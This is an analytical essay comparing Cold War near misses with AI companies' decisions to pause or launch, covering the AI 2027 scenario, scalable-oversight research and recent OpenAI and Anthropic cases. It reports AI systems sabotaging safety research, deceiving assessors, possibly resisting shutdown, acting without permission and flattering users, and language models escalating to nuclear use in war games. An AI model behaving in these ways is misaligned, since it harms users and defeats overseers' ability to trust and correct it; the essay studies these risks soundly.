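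The grander versions of these stories hold only if Petrov and Arkhipov were decisive. Tegmark said that, thanks to Arkhipov, the day of the award was not the 55th anniversary of a third world war. That is true only if every step between Savitsky's order and a general war would have gone wrong without him. An entry on Petrov on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, quotes a description of his report as "the most important decision of all time". Nobody can rank it that high without knowing how likely a war was.

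One person can also make things worse, as Lieutenant Tyler did when he told the radar operators not to worry, and as the Thiokol vice president did when he withdrew his objection to launching *Challenger*. The claim that one person can matter is therefore true but offers little comfort. The LessWrong post *Petrov Day is not about unilateral action* argues instead that humanity failed by letting so much depend on a few people's small and difficult decisions. That moral fits the record better than a search for heroes, because it holds whether or not Petrov's decision changed the outcome.

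### That people usually hold back

Hardly anyone who writes about AI states this outright, but a listener can easily infer it from several stories about people who refused. Anyone who trusts that a sensible person will be on duty is also relying on it.

Predicting from these stories whether AI company staff would hold back requires a count of how often people in similar positions did. The three stories can't provide that count, because tellers chose them for their endings, and at Trinity the scientists went ahead. Surveys of near misses are better evidence, since nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the incidents they list. But the restraint they record is that of whole systems, with rules, superiors and second sensors, and most of the officers involved needed permission to fire. The staff of an AI company are under no such rule, and their job is to build the AI.

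Some admirers of Petrov believe the opposite. Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, an extract from Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie's book *The New Fire*, says he believed most of his colleagues "would have begun a war". This exaggerates his remark to the BBC, which was only about reporting the alarm.

### That human judgement should stay in the loop

The case records support part of this claim. In 1983 a computer gave its highest reliability rating to an attack that was not happening, and a person corrected it. But a general rule also requires that people in such posts do better than the machine more often than they do worse. The crew of the *Vincennes* reported a diving fighter when the computer showed the aircraft, an airliner, climbing. The Chatham House article that praises Petrov gives another counterexample, in which American Patriot missile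 batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although human operators were in the loop.

Buchanan and Imbrie write that it was sheer luck that Petrov was on duty, and that this particular human made all the difference. This is a further problem with their version, because the more exceptional a writer makes Petrov, the less his story supports relying on an ordinary officer in the same job. If only one officer in ten would have doubted the computer, a human check would have let through nine in ten false alarms. If Podvig is right that somebody further up would have caught the mistake, human checks look much more reliable, but then Petrov did not save the world alone.

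An article republished by the Stanley Center, an American foundation concerned with nuclear risk, grants that another officer might well have trusted the warning system. It argues that having a person only notionally in the loop is not enough, because automation tends to impair human decisions. Petrov's role was more than notional, since he knew the software, his operators could look for the missiles through a separate telescope, and he could phone someone. These facts support a narrower rule, that a human check is worth having when the person has independent evidence, some time and another person to consult. The Soviet remedy of 1984 was a second satellite with a different view.

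D'Souza (2026) writes in *Man and machine* that Petrov "paused for a while to think". This detail is worth keeping because a human check is unlikely to work if the system leaves no time to pause.

A better argument for keeping a person in nuclear launch decisions doesn't depend on Petrov. A country whose forces can survive an attack loses little by waiting for a person to confirm that the attack is real.

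### That developers should calculate first

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study a plan in which a trusted AI supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. They call the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control the Compton constant, after the story that Compton and his colleagues put an upper limit on the chance of igniting the atmosphere. They give that limit as three in 100,000, which is ten times too large, since Buck's figure was three in a million. They call the story "apocryphal" but then state as fact that the estimate made Compton support the Trinity test.

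These mistakes don't affect their mathematics, which goes further than the legend does. If a failure would be permanent and the risk *p* recurs at intervals of length *τ*, the chance of still being in control after a time *t* is:

*P*(*t*) = (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*/*τ*</sup>

From this they derive a "half-life", the time after which the chance of having avoided disaster falls to one half. If developers took a 1% risk once a year, the half-life would be about 69 years, and at 10% it would be less than seven. Taking a 1% risk every month would cut it to under six years. Trinity was a single trial, and someone who thinks of AI as another Trinity may check one system carefully and forget how many will follow.

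The claim works as a lesson from history only if the physicists calculated the risk before the test, let the result govern the decision, and used a trustworthy method. They probably did calculate the risk beforehand, although the surviving report dates from the following year. The only evidence that the result governed the decision is Buck's doubtful interview, and the physicists exploded the bomb without the further experiments that Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted. The method holds up well because of the report's pessimistic assumptions and the wide margin on temperature.

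AI developers have no equivalent of that margin. Among the experts whom Engels and colleagues cite, Yann LeCun thinks the danger is negligible; Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts it at 10% to 20%; and Geoffrey Hinton, in their reading, thinks loss of control is the most likely result. To study the risk, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which a weaker "guard" tries to catch a stronger opponent. At a gap where the stronger player of an ordinary game would win about ten times in eleven, they estimated that the guard would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game. The highest figure came from a game in which guessing would succeed 50% of the time. They say these are not estimates of the real risk, because the games are simplified and the deceivers were only following prompts.

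The word "constant" is also misleading, because physical laws determine whether air burns, but the chance of losing control of an AI depends on what its developers do. Unlike nitrogen, the AI may also affect the calculation, since a system trying to pass a safety assessment might deceive the assessors.

Calculation is still useful, but it is better at justifying a halt than a launch. Suppose a company calculates a 40% chance of disaster and is 90% sure that its method is sound. The real risk is then at least 36%, which is unacceptable despite the doubt about the method. A very small figure is a much weaker reason to launch, because nearly all the real risk may come from the chance that the method is wrong, as Ord and his co-authors pointed out.

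### The vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast in the form of a story, contains the most detailed branch decision in writing about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the first of its five writers, used to work at OpenAI. By September 2027 in the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has built Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Then warning signs appear. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when staff add random noise to the model, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage the work. Probes that read its internal activity flag thoughts about deception and takeover, though such probes also give false alarms.

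The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it can run more tests. A whistleblower leaks its memo to the press, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders. The chief executive proposes extra training and monitoring as a compromise that would let work continue at almost full speed. The story then has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and by the end of 2030 AI has killed nearly everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, and people keep control.

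The table compares this vote with the three historical decisions.

| | Petrov | B-59 | Trinity | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | About five minutes | Minutes, after hours of pursuit | About three years | Weeks |
| Who decided | One officer, with several levels above him | A captain and his senior officers | Scientists and generals | Ten committee members |
| Evidence of danger | A clear alarm that was false | Explosions, and silence from Moscow | A calculation using unmeasured reaction rates | Several weak signs that were true |
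| Rival | The United States | American ships overhead | Germany, until it surrendered in May 1945 | A Chinese company two months behind |
| Does the choice recur? | At each alarm | Only in another such hunt | With each new kind of bomb | Within weeks |
| If nobody does anything more | No missile leaves | No torpedo leaves | The test takes place | Agent-4 keeps working |

The last row matters most. Petrov and Arkhipov prevented an act that nobody had yet carried out, whereas Agent-4 already runs OpenBrain's computer security and much of its daily business. A committee that can't make up its mind is therefore in effect choosing to let Agent-4 continue. If it deliberated for a month with Agent-4 still running, the system it suspects would make about four years of progress. Petrov could gain information by waiting, since radars would soon have shown an empty sky, but the committee can gain information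 that way only if it first stops or isolates Agent-4.

In *AI 2027*, even the vote to slow down doesn't halt the work. OpenBrain first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, which forces them to send one another messages in English. Staff then question isolated copies and catch them in contradictory lies before shutting Agent-4 down. Its replacement speeds up research 20 times instead of 70, and the company loses its lead. Soon afterwards the leaders must decide whether to seize rivals' computers and whether to make a deal with China. In 1983 Petrov could settle the matter for the night with one telephone call. Stopping an AI project would take many decisions in a row, and the people who want to continue could reopen the question at each one.

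A follow-up scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind and revisits the assumption that the company can simply shut Agent-4 down. An AI might resist being shut down, whereas a missile cannot resist an officer's decision not to fire it.

A committee also changes how much influence one person has. In *AI 2027*, two members have to change sides to turn one ending into the other, so no single vote separates them. Suppose that slowing down needs six votes out of ten and that each of the other nine members is equally likely to vote either way. One member's vote then settles the matter only if exactly five of the nine want to slow down, which happens about 25% of the time. If each has only a 30% chance of wanting to slow down, it happens about 7% of the time. Either chance is still a large influence for one person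 to have over such an outcome. The whistleblower also matters, but the leak comes before both endings, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The slower ending follows from public pressure and the members' own fears.

Rivalry weakens the analogy further. When Petrov reported a false alarm, no other Soviet officer was about to confirm an attack, but if OpenBrain stops, its Chinese rival carries on. Fortune (2026) reports experts' view that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious competitors. If five developers each had a 90% chance of holding back and decided independently, the chance that all five would hold back is 59%. The companies' choices would probably influence one another, which could raise or lower that figure. Restraint by one developer protects the world only if the others follow, and an award to an individual can't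 ensure that they do.

Trinity is the closest of the three stories to decisions on AI. As with AI, the work was already under way, people with power wanted a result by a certain date, and holding back meant stopping. Zhao's comparison with the Manhattan Project is therefore partly apt. The project continued after Germany had surrendered, and the date of the Potsdam meeting hurried the test. The physicists accepted a risk to the people downwind, but they thought they had ruled out igniting the air, so the record does not show them accepting a known risk to everyone for the sake of a race.

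The argument at OpenBrain also resembles the telephone conference before the *Challenger* launch. The engineers at Thiokol ended up trying to prove that the seals would fail, and OpenBrain's safety team likewise loses ground because its evidence is inconclusive. A reader who wants a historical warning about AI companies would learn more from that conference than from B-59.

The vote is fiction, however, and can't show how a real committee would behave. The authors first wrote the ending in which the race continues, because it seemed most plausible to them, and later added a more hopeful one. They think the vote to slow down is the better choice but do not endorse everything that follows from it. By July 2026 they were recommending an international deal with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).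 They would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, so that less would depend on one vote.

### Honouring conduct

Many people who tell these stories aren't trying to predict anything. Babcock says the Petrov Day ceremony is meant to make catastrophic risk "emotionally salient" for people who already believe in it. *2025 Petrov day speech* values the day for its sense of community and trust, and for taking responsibility for the ultimate consequences of one's actions. A funeral speech or an award can honor someone without estimating how often people behave as well as they did.

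Honouring someone still requires getting the facts about their conduct right. The facts about Petrov are mostly right, and even Podvig admires what he did. The ceremony's account of Arkhipov depends on a vote among three officers that neither he nor Orlov described. The ceremony's readers could honour him just as well for the version in which he saw a signal lamp and called his captain back.

Teaching that a danger is real requires even less historical evidence, because a single case is enough. One case is also enough to support Babcock's inference about AI, that nuclear weapons show safety is not certain.

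Babcock's staging of the lesson may also avoid the false comfort that Tinsley and her colleagues found people taking from near misses. During the stories of B-59 and Petrov, someone holds a lit candle over a pile of papers on which the guests have written the names of their ancestors and things they have recently learned. This presents each event as a disaster that almost happened, and people in the experiments became more careful when they saw near misses that way. Babcock also includes Paul Ehrlich's failed 1968 forecast that hundreds of millions would starve, which reminds the guests that predictions of catastrophe can be wrong, and the treaty that protected the ozone layer, a success not owed to a lone hero.

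## Exercises, simulations and actual decisions about AI

The committee that votes in *AI 2027* is fictional, but people have used tabletop exercises to play out choices much like the one it faces, and researchers have given similar roles to language models. AI companies have also begun to make such choices in reality and have publicly disclosed some of them.

### Officials who would not launch

During the Cold War, senior American officials played many war games that involved possible nuclear war. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined the declassified records and found that the players decided not to launch. They wanted to avoid retaliation, but they also worried that their reputations would suffer or thought conventional weapons would work better.

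These games are better evidence of how often people hold back than any list of heroes, because nobody decided to hold a game based on whether its players would show restraint. The selection is still imperfect, since the government chose which records to release and may have been slower to release a game that ended in a nuclear strike.

A simulated strike kills nobody, which could bias the results in either direction. Players may be bolder than real leaders because they have nothing to lose, which would make their reluctance stronger evidence that real leaders would hold back. But players are also rested, safe and certain that no missiles are coming, so they may be more cautious than real leaders. No game reproduces Savitsky's state of mind after four hours of explosions. Of the motives Pauly found, a game can make only concern for reputation real, because an official who fires first may have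 to do it in front of colleagues.

The games' results also match what leaders have done. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, writes that history's answer to the question in Pauly's title is "an almost unqualified no", with President Truman as the exception. Exercises about AI have no comparable history to be checked against.

### Exercises about AI

The longest-running of these is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes people playing the leaders of the United States and China and the executives of companies including Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The facilitators ran 43 games over four years, for a total of almost 200 hours of play. According to Axios, the project bears out the fear that runaway competition will drive people to adopt unsafe technology recklessly.

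How much the 43 games add to the fear depends on their rules. The designers of any game about AI have to make assumptions about things nobody knows, such as how fast the technology improves and how much safety work slows a company down. If they assume that safety work slows a company a lot and that the prize is large, players will race, so 43 games under similar rules are closer to one experiment than to 43 independent ones. The evidence would be stronger if players still raced when the designers changed those assumptions. The facilitators, who built the game, also drew the lessons from their own sessions, so most of the evidence about what happened comes from them.

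The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, runs an exercise based on that scenario. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, described it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Players begin with the scenario's timetable for superhuman AI, but the choices of groups such as the American and Chinese governments can lead to endings other than the two in the scenario.

Players who accept that timetable at the start can't test it, but they can find out which choices a group in that position thinks of and which it overlooks. Adler's title is about how the exercise affected him. Detailed scenarios of the missile crisis also swayed the experts Tetlock and Lebow studied, which is a reason for some caution about such effects.

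*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise by RAND, an American research institute. The players form a simulated Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the US president. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, staff present possible courses of action, and the players recommend one.

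RAND's "Day After" exercises resemble a real decision more closely than cards and dice do, but they end with a committee's advice, which a president may reject. Each also begins with an acute crisis, after the choice whether to build the system has been made. Four runs are too few to establish how such committees usually behave. If half of all committees would favour some course, four in a row would still favour it about 6% of the time.

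### Language models as national leaders

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of a simulated nuclear crisis between two rival leaders, played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The study covered 21 games, 329 turns and roughly 780,000 words of reasoning, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026), a news summary that also discusses it. In 95% of the games, which must mean 20 of the 21, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for a battlefield.

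Strategic nuclear attacks, those aimed at an enemy's homeland, were rare but did happen. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. When both sides' threats were highly credible, the conflict sped up, although strategists usually expect credible threats to deter. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

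The 95% figure is a share of games, and longer games give more opportunities to use a nuclear weapon. The games averaged nearly 16 turns. If the chance of a first nuclear use were the same on every turn, about 18% per turn would be enough to produce the result. At that rate, a nuclear weapon would be used in about 62% of five-turn games. Both of these rates are worrying, but the same model behaviour could be reported as 18%, 62% or 95%, depending on whether the figure covers one turn, five turns or a full game.

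The headlines were still alarming. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, noted that the word "bloodthirsty" had appeared. The contrast with Pauly's officials is striking, but the two groups played different games. The officials had colleagues in the room and perhaps careers to consider. The models had neither, and may have treated the crisis as a game because it was simulated.

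A fair comparison would give humans and models the same scenario. Lamparth and colleagues tried this in 2024, comparing expert humans with language models in war games, and found differences in behaviour, but their models are now several generations old. Payne's models are also out of date. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) covers more than a single crisis, with scenarios on the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control as well as escalation. That range matters because a model that only plays a leader in a confrontation has few chances to cooperate.

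These model results are not evidence about how people will decide whether to stop an AI project, though they would become relevant if leaders in a crisis asked such models for advice. On B-59, Savitsky got out of the crisis by surfacing among the American ships. This was a kind of withdrawal, and Payne's models never chose to withdraw.

### OpenAI launches a flattering model

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. A few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained how it had come to launch it.

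OpenAI tested new versions of the model in several ways. Automatic evaluations scored them on qualities such as mathematics, coding and personality, and safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff then talked to the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions.

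The scores for OpenAI's update were generally good, and users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No test in the launch process measured flattery. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and later said this was the wrong call.

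The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI's test could share a bias with the model's training. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A model that pleases people too much will also do well in a test of whether people are pleased.

OpenAI mentions no deadline or rival in its account, so the only visible pressure to launch came from the good numbers. The testers had no numbers to support their concerns, and Boisjoly had the same difficulty on the eve of the *Challenger* launch. OpenAI doesn't identify the people who argued for or against the launch, or say whether any of the testers pressed the point.

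The outcome alone doesn't show whether the testers were wise and the managers foolish. That also depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. Suppose that one in 20 of the updates that pass every other test is harmful, that testers are uneasy about 80% of the harmful ones, and that releasing a harmful update is ten times as bad as holding back a good one. Withholding an update is then better whenever its chance of harm exceeds about 9%. If testers are also uneasy about 20% of harmless updates, their unease raises the chance of harm to about 17%, and the company should wait. If they are uneasy about half of the harmless ones, the chance is about 8%, and launching is defensible.

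The figures are invented, but OpenAI could replace one of them with a real one. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before its account. It must have some idea of what the testers thought of the other updates, but it published only the doubts that proved right.

The company changed its rules and promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Until then it had used its tests for deception mainly to track progress.

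### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

The next public test of that promise came 17 months later. On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the report the same day. It conceded that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

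Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, gives the fullest account of the evidence, based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had done. It was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

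OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat both kinds of fault as reasons to block a launch, so the decision is consistent with the promise, but that doesn't show that the promise caused it. Summer reports of AI systems going rogue had made a bad launch much more embarrassing, and Jain had test results that compared the model with its predecessor. The case that went wrong in 2025 was harder, because every number looked good and a few people were uneasy. OpenAI has not reported facing a case like that since.

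Jain explained the decision to the press, but none of these reports names the person who made it or says whether anyone opposed it. A later retelling could easily credit the head of safety systems alone with stopping Astra. She may deserve the credit, but so may the researchers who raised the concerns, or the executives who gave up a launch the company had planned to make within weeks.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" and notes that it had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns. He still finds it worrying that a private company gets to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. His objection would stand even if OpenAI had judged perfectly, because a company that can cancel a release on its own authority can also go ahead with one.

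Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the cancellation prevented any harm. Ground radars could confirm Petrov's judgement within about a quarter of an hour, and users exposed the fault in GPT-4o over a weekend, but outsiders can't observe what an unreleased model would have done. OpenAI could give them some evidence by publishing the test results for both models. The cancellation also applied to only one model. The company said it would turn to improving the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable still.

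### Anthropic delays a training run

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic, the company he heads, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and it is where most of the model's learning happens. He said the company wanted to better protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to steal to copy it, and to better align the model's behaviour with human intentions and values. The delay was meant to hold the company to "a higher standard of safety", he wrote, and was not prompted by any incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred.

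Anthropic had paused before, in response to something that had gone wrong. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported in early September that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. In November the company acted instead on its own judgement that its precautions were not yet good enough for the next model, which is closer to the choice that writers on AI have in mind when they cite Petrov.

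Anthropic was under both commercial pressure and pressure from critics of its safety record. Amodei said the leading American companies in the AI race are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is "very substantial". The company had also just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and days earlier a coalition of critics had declared that it was not a safe AI company.

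Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares rose about 7% after the announcement. If investors welcomed the delay, pausing cost the company less than talk of a race suggests. But rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption spread the same weekend and may have moved the price. The rumours had some basis, since on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Amodei's statement can still be accurate, because a discovery is not an incident. But he probably knew a good deal that week that people judging his reasons did not.

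The claim that Anthropic paused pretraining for six weeks depends on when it would otherwise have started, which only Anthropic can say. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, asked whether the company might just have finished one round of pretraining and be moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably provoke a whistleblower. The announcement also came with staffing changes, which are harder to fake. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others.

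#### What six weeks buys

The AI Futures Project put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is much shorter than the delay mainly because the company's research continues while the training run is on hold.

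*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said it would try out a 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier", before using it in research to improve later models. The project estimates that this shorter wait would have more effect because it recurs. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which in the model would delay these milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

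These figures are medians from wide distributions. The project is also not neutral, since it wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. However, Lifland volunteered that the figure for the six-week delay was probably too low, which weakens his own criticism.

Lifland and Amodei are also measuring different things. Six weeks may be half of a company's lead over its nearest rival and still barely change when somebody builds a dangerous system. Their larger disagreement is about what it would take to make the risk small. Amodei thinks that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small", and he calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so will probably need an international agreement. If he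 is right, a delay of weeks would be useful mostly as practice for a longer one.

One commenter on the LessWrong post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone by comparing odds. If the company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it gets there first and 60% if somebody else does, stopping altogether makes a good result less likely. A short delay could still be worthwhile on the same figures. If the company has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good result is 70%. If a delay cuts its chance of being first to 45%, the delay is worthwhile as long as the extra work raises the 80% to at least a little over 82%.

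That is a low bar, and it makes a short delay easy to justify even for a company that believes in the race. The weak part of the argument is the gap between 80% and 60%. Each company may believe that it is the careful one, and they cannot all be right. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Anthropic would make that judgment too.

### Which decisions become public

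Amodei wrote that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision. A list of only the sacrifices, like a list of famous refusals, leaves out the cases that went the other way.

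Suppose a company faces 20 doubtful decisions in a year, holds back in four and goes ahead in 16. It announces three of the four cases of restraint, since they reflect well on it. The public learns of only one decision to go ahead, because it went wrong. Outsiders then know of four decisions, three of them cautious, and may conclude that the company holds back 75% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

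The invented company isn't meant to accuse any real one, but the known cases do look like what such a filter would produce. GPT-4o is the only one of them in which a launch went ahead despite doubts, and OpenAI described those doubts after the update had failed.

| Decision | How the public learned of it | What could show whether it was right |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches the GPT-4o update | From users' experience, then from OpenAI after the withdrawal | The update's effect on users, clear within days |
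| Anthropic pauses training in the summer of 2026 | From Anthropic, after the event | A record of later incidents |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | From a newspaper, with OpenAI's confirmation | The full test results |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | From Anthropic, during the delay | Evidence of better security and alignment before training starts |

Companies do sometimes announce that they are loosening their rules. In February 2026, according to TBPN Digest, Anthropic relaxed core safety commitments, citing competition and the lack of federal regulation. This would have been hard to do quietly because the commitments were public. A decision to launch a particular model over a tester's objection is easier to keep quiet, since there is no earlier public version to compare it with.

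Finding a company's true rate would require a list of every model about which staff raised a serious concern, with a record of whether the company launched, changed or dropped it, and what followed. Company staff could compile such a list but have little reason to publish it. Amodei has proposed that the law require AI companies to give independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee, and he says Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could count and report decisions to proceed as well as decisions to wait, if their terms allow it.
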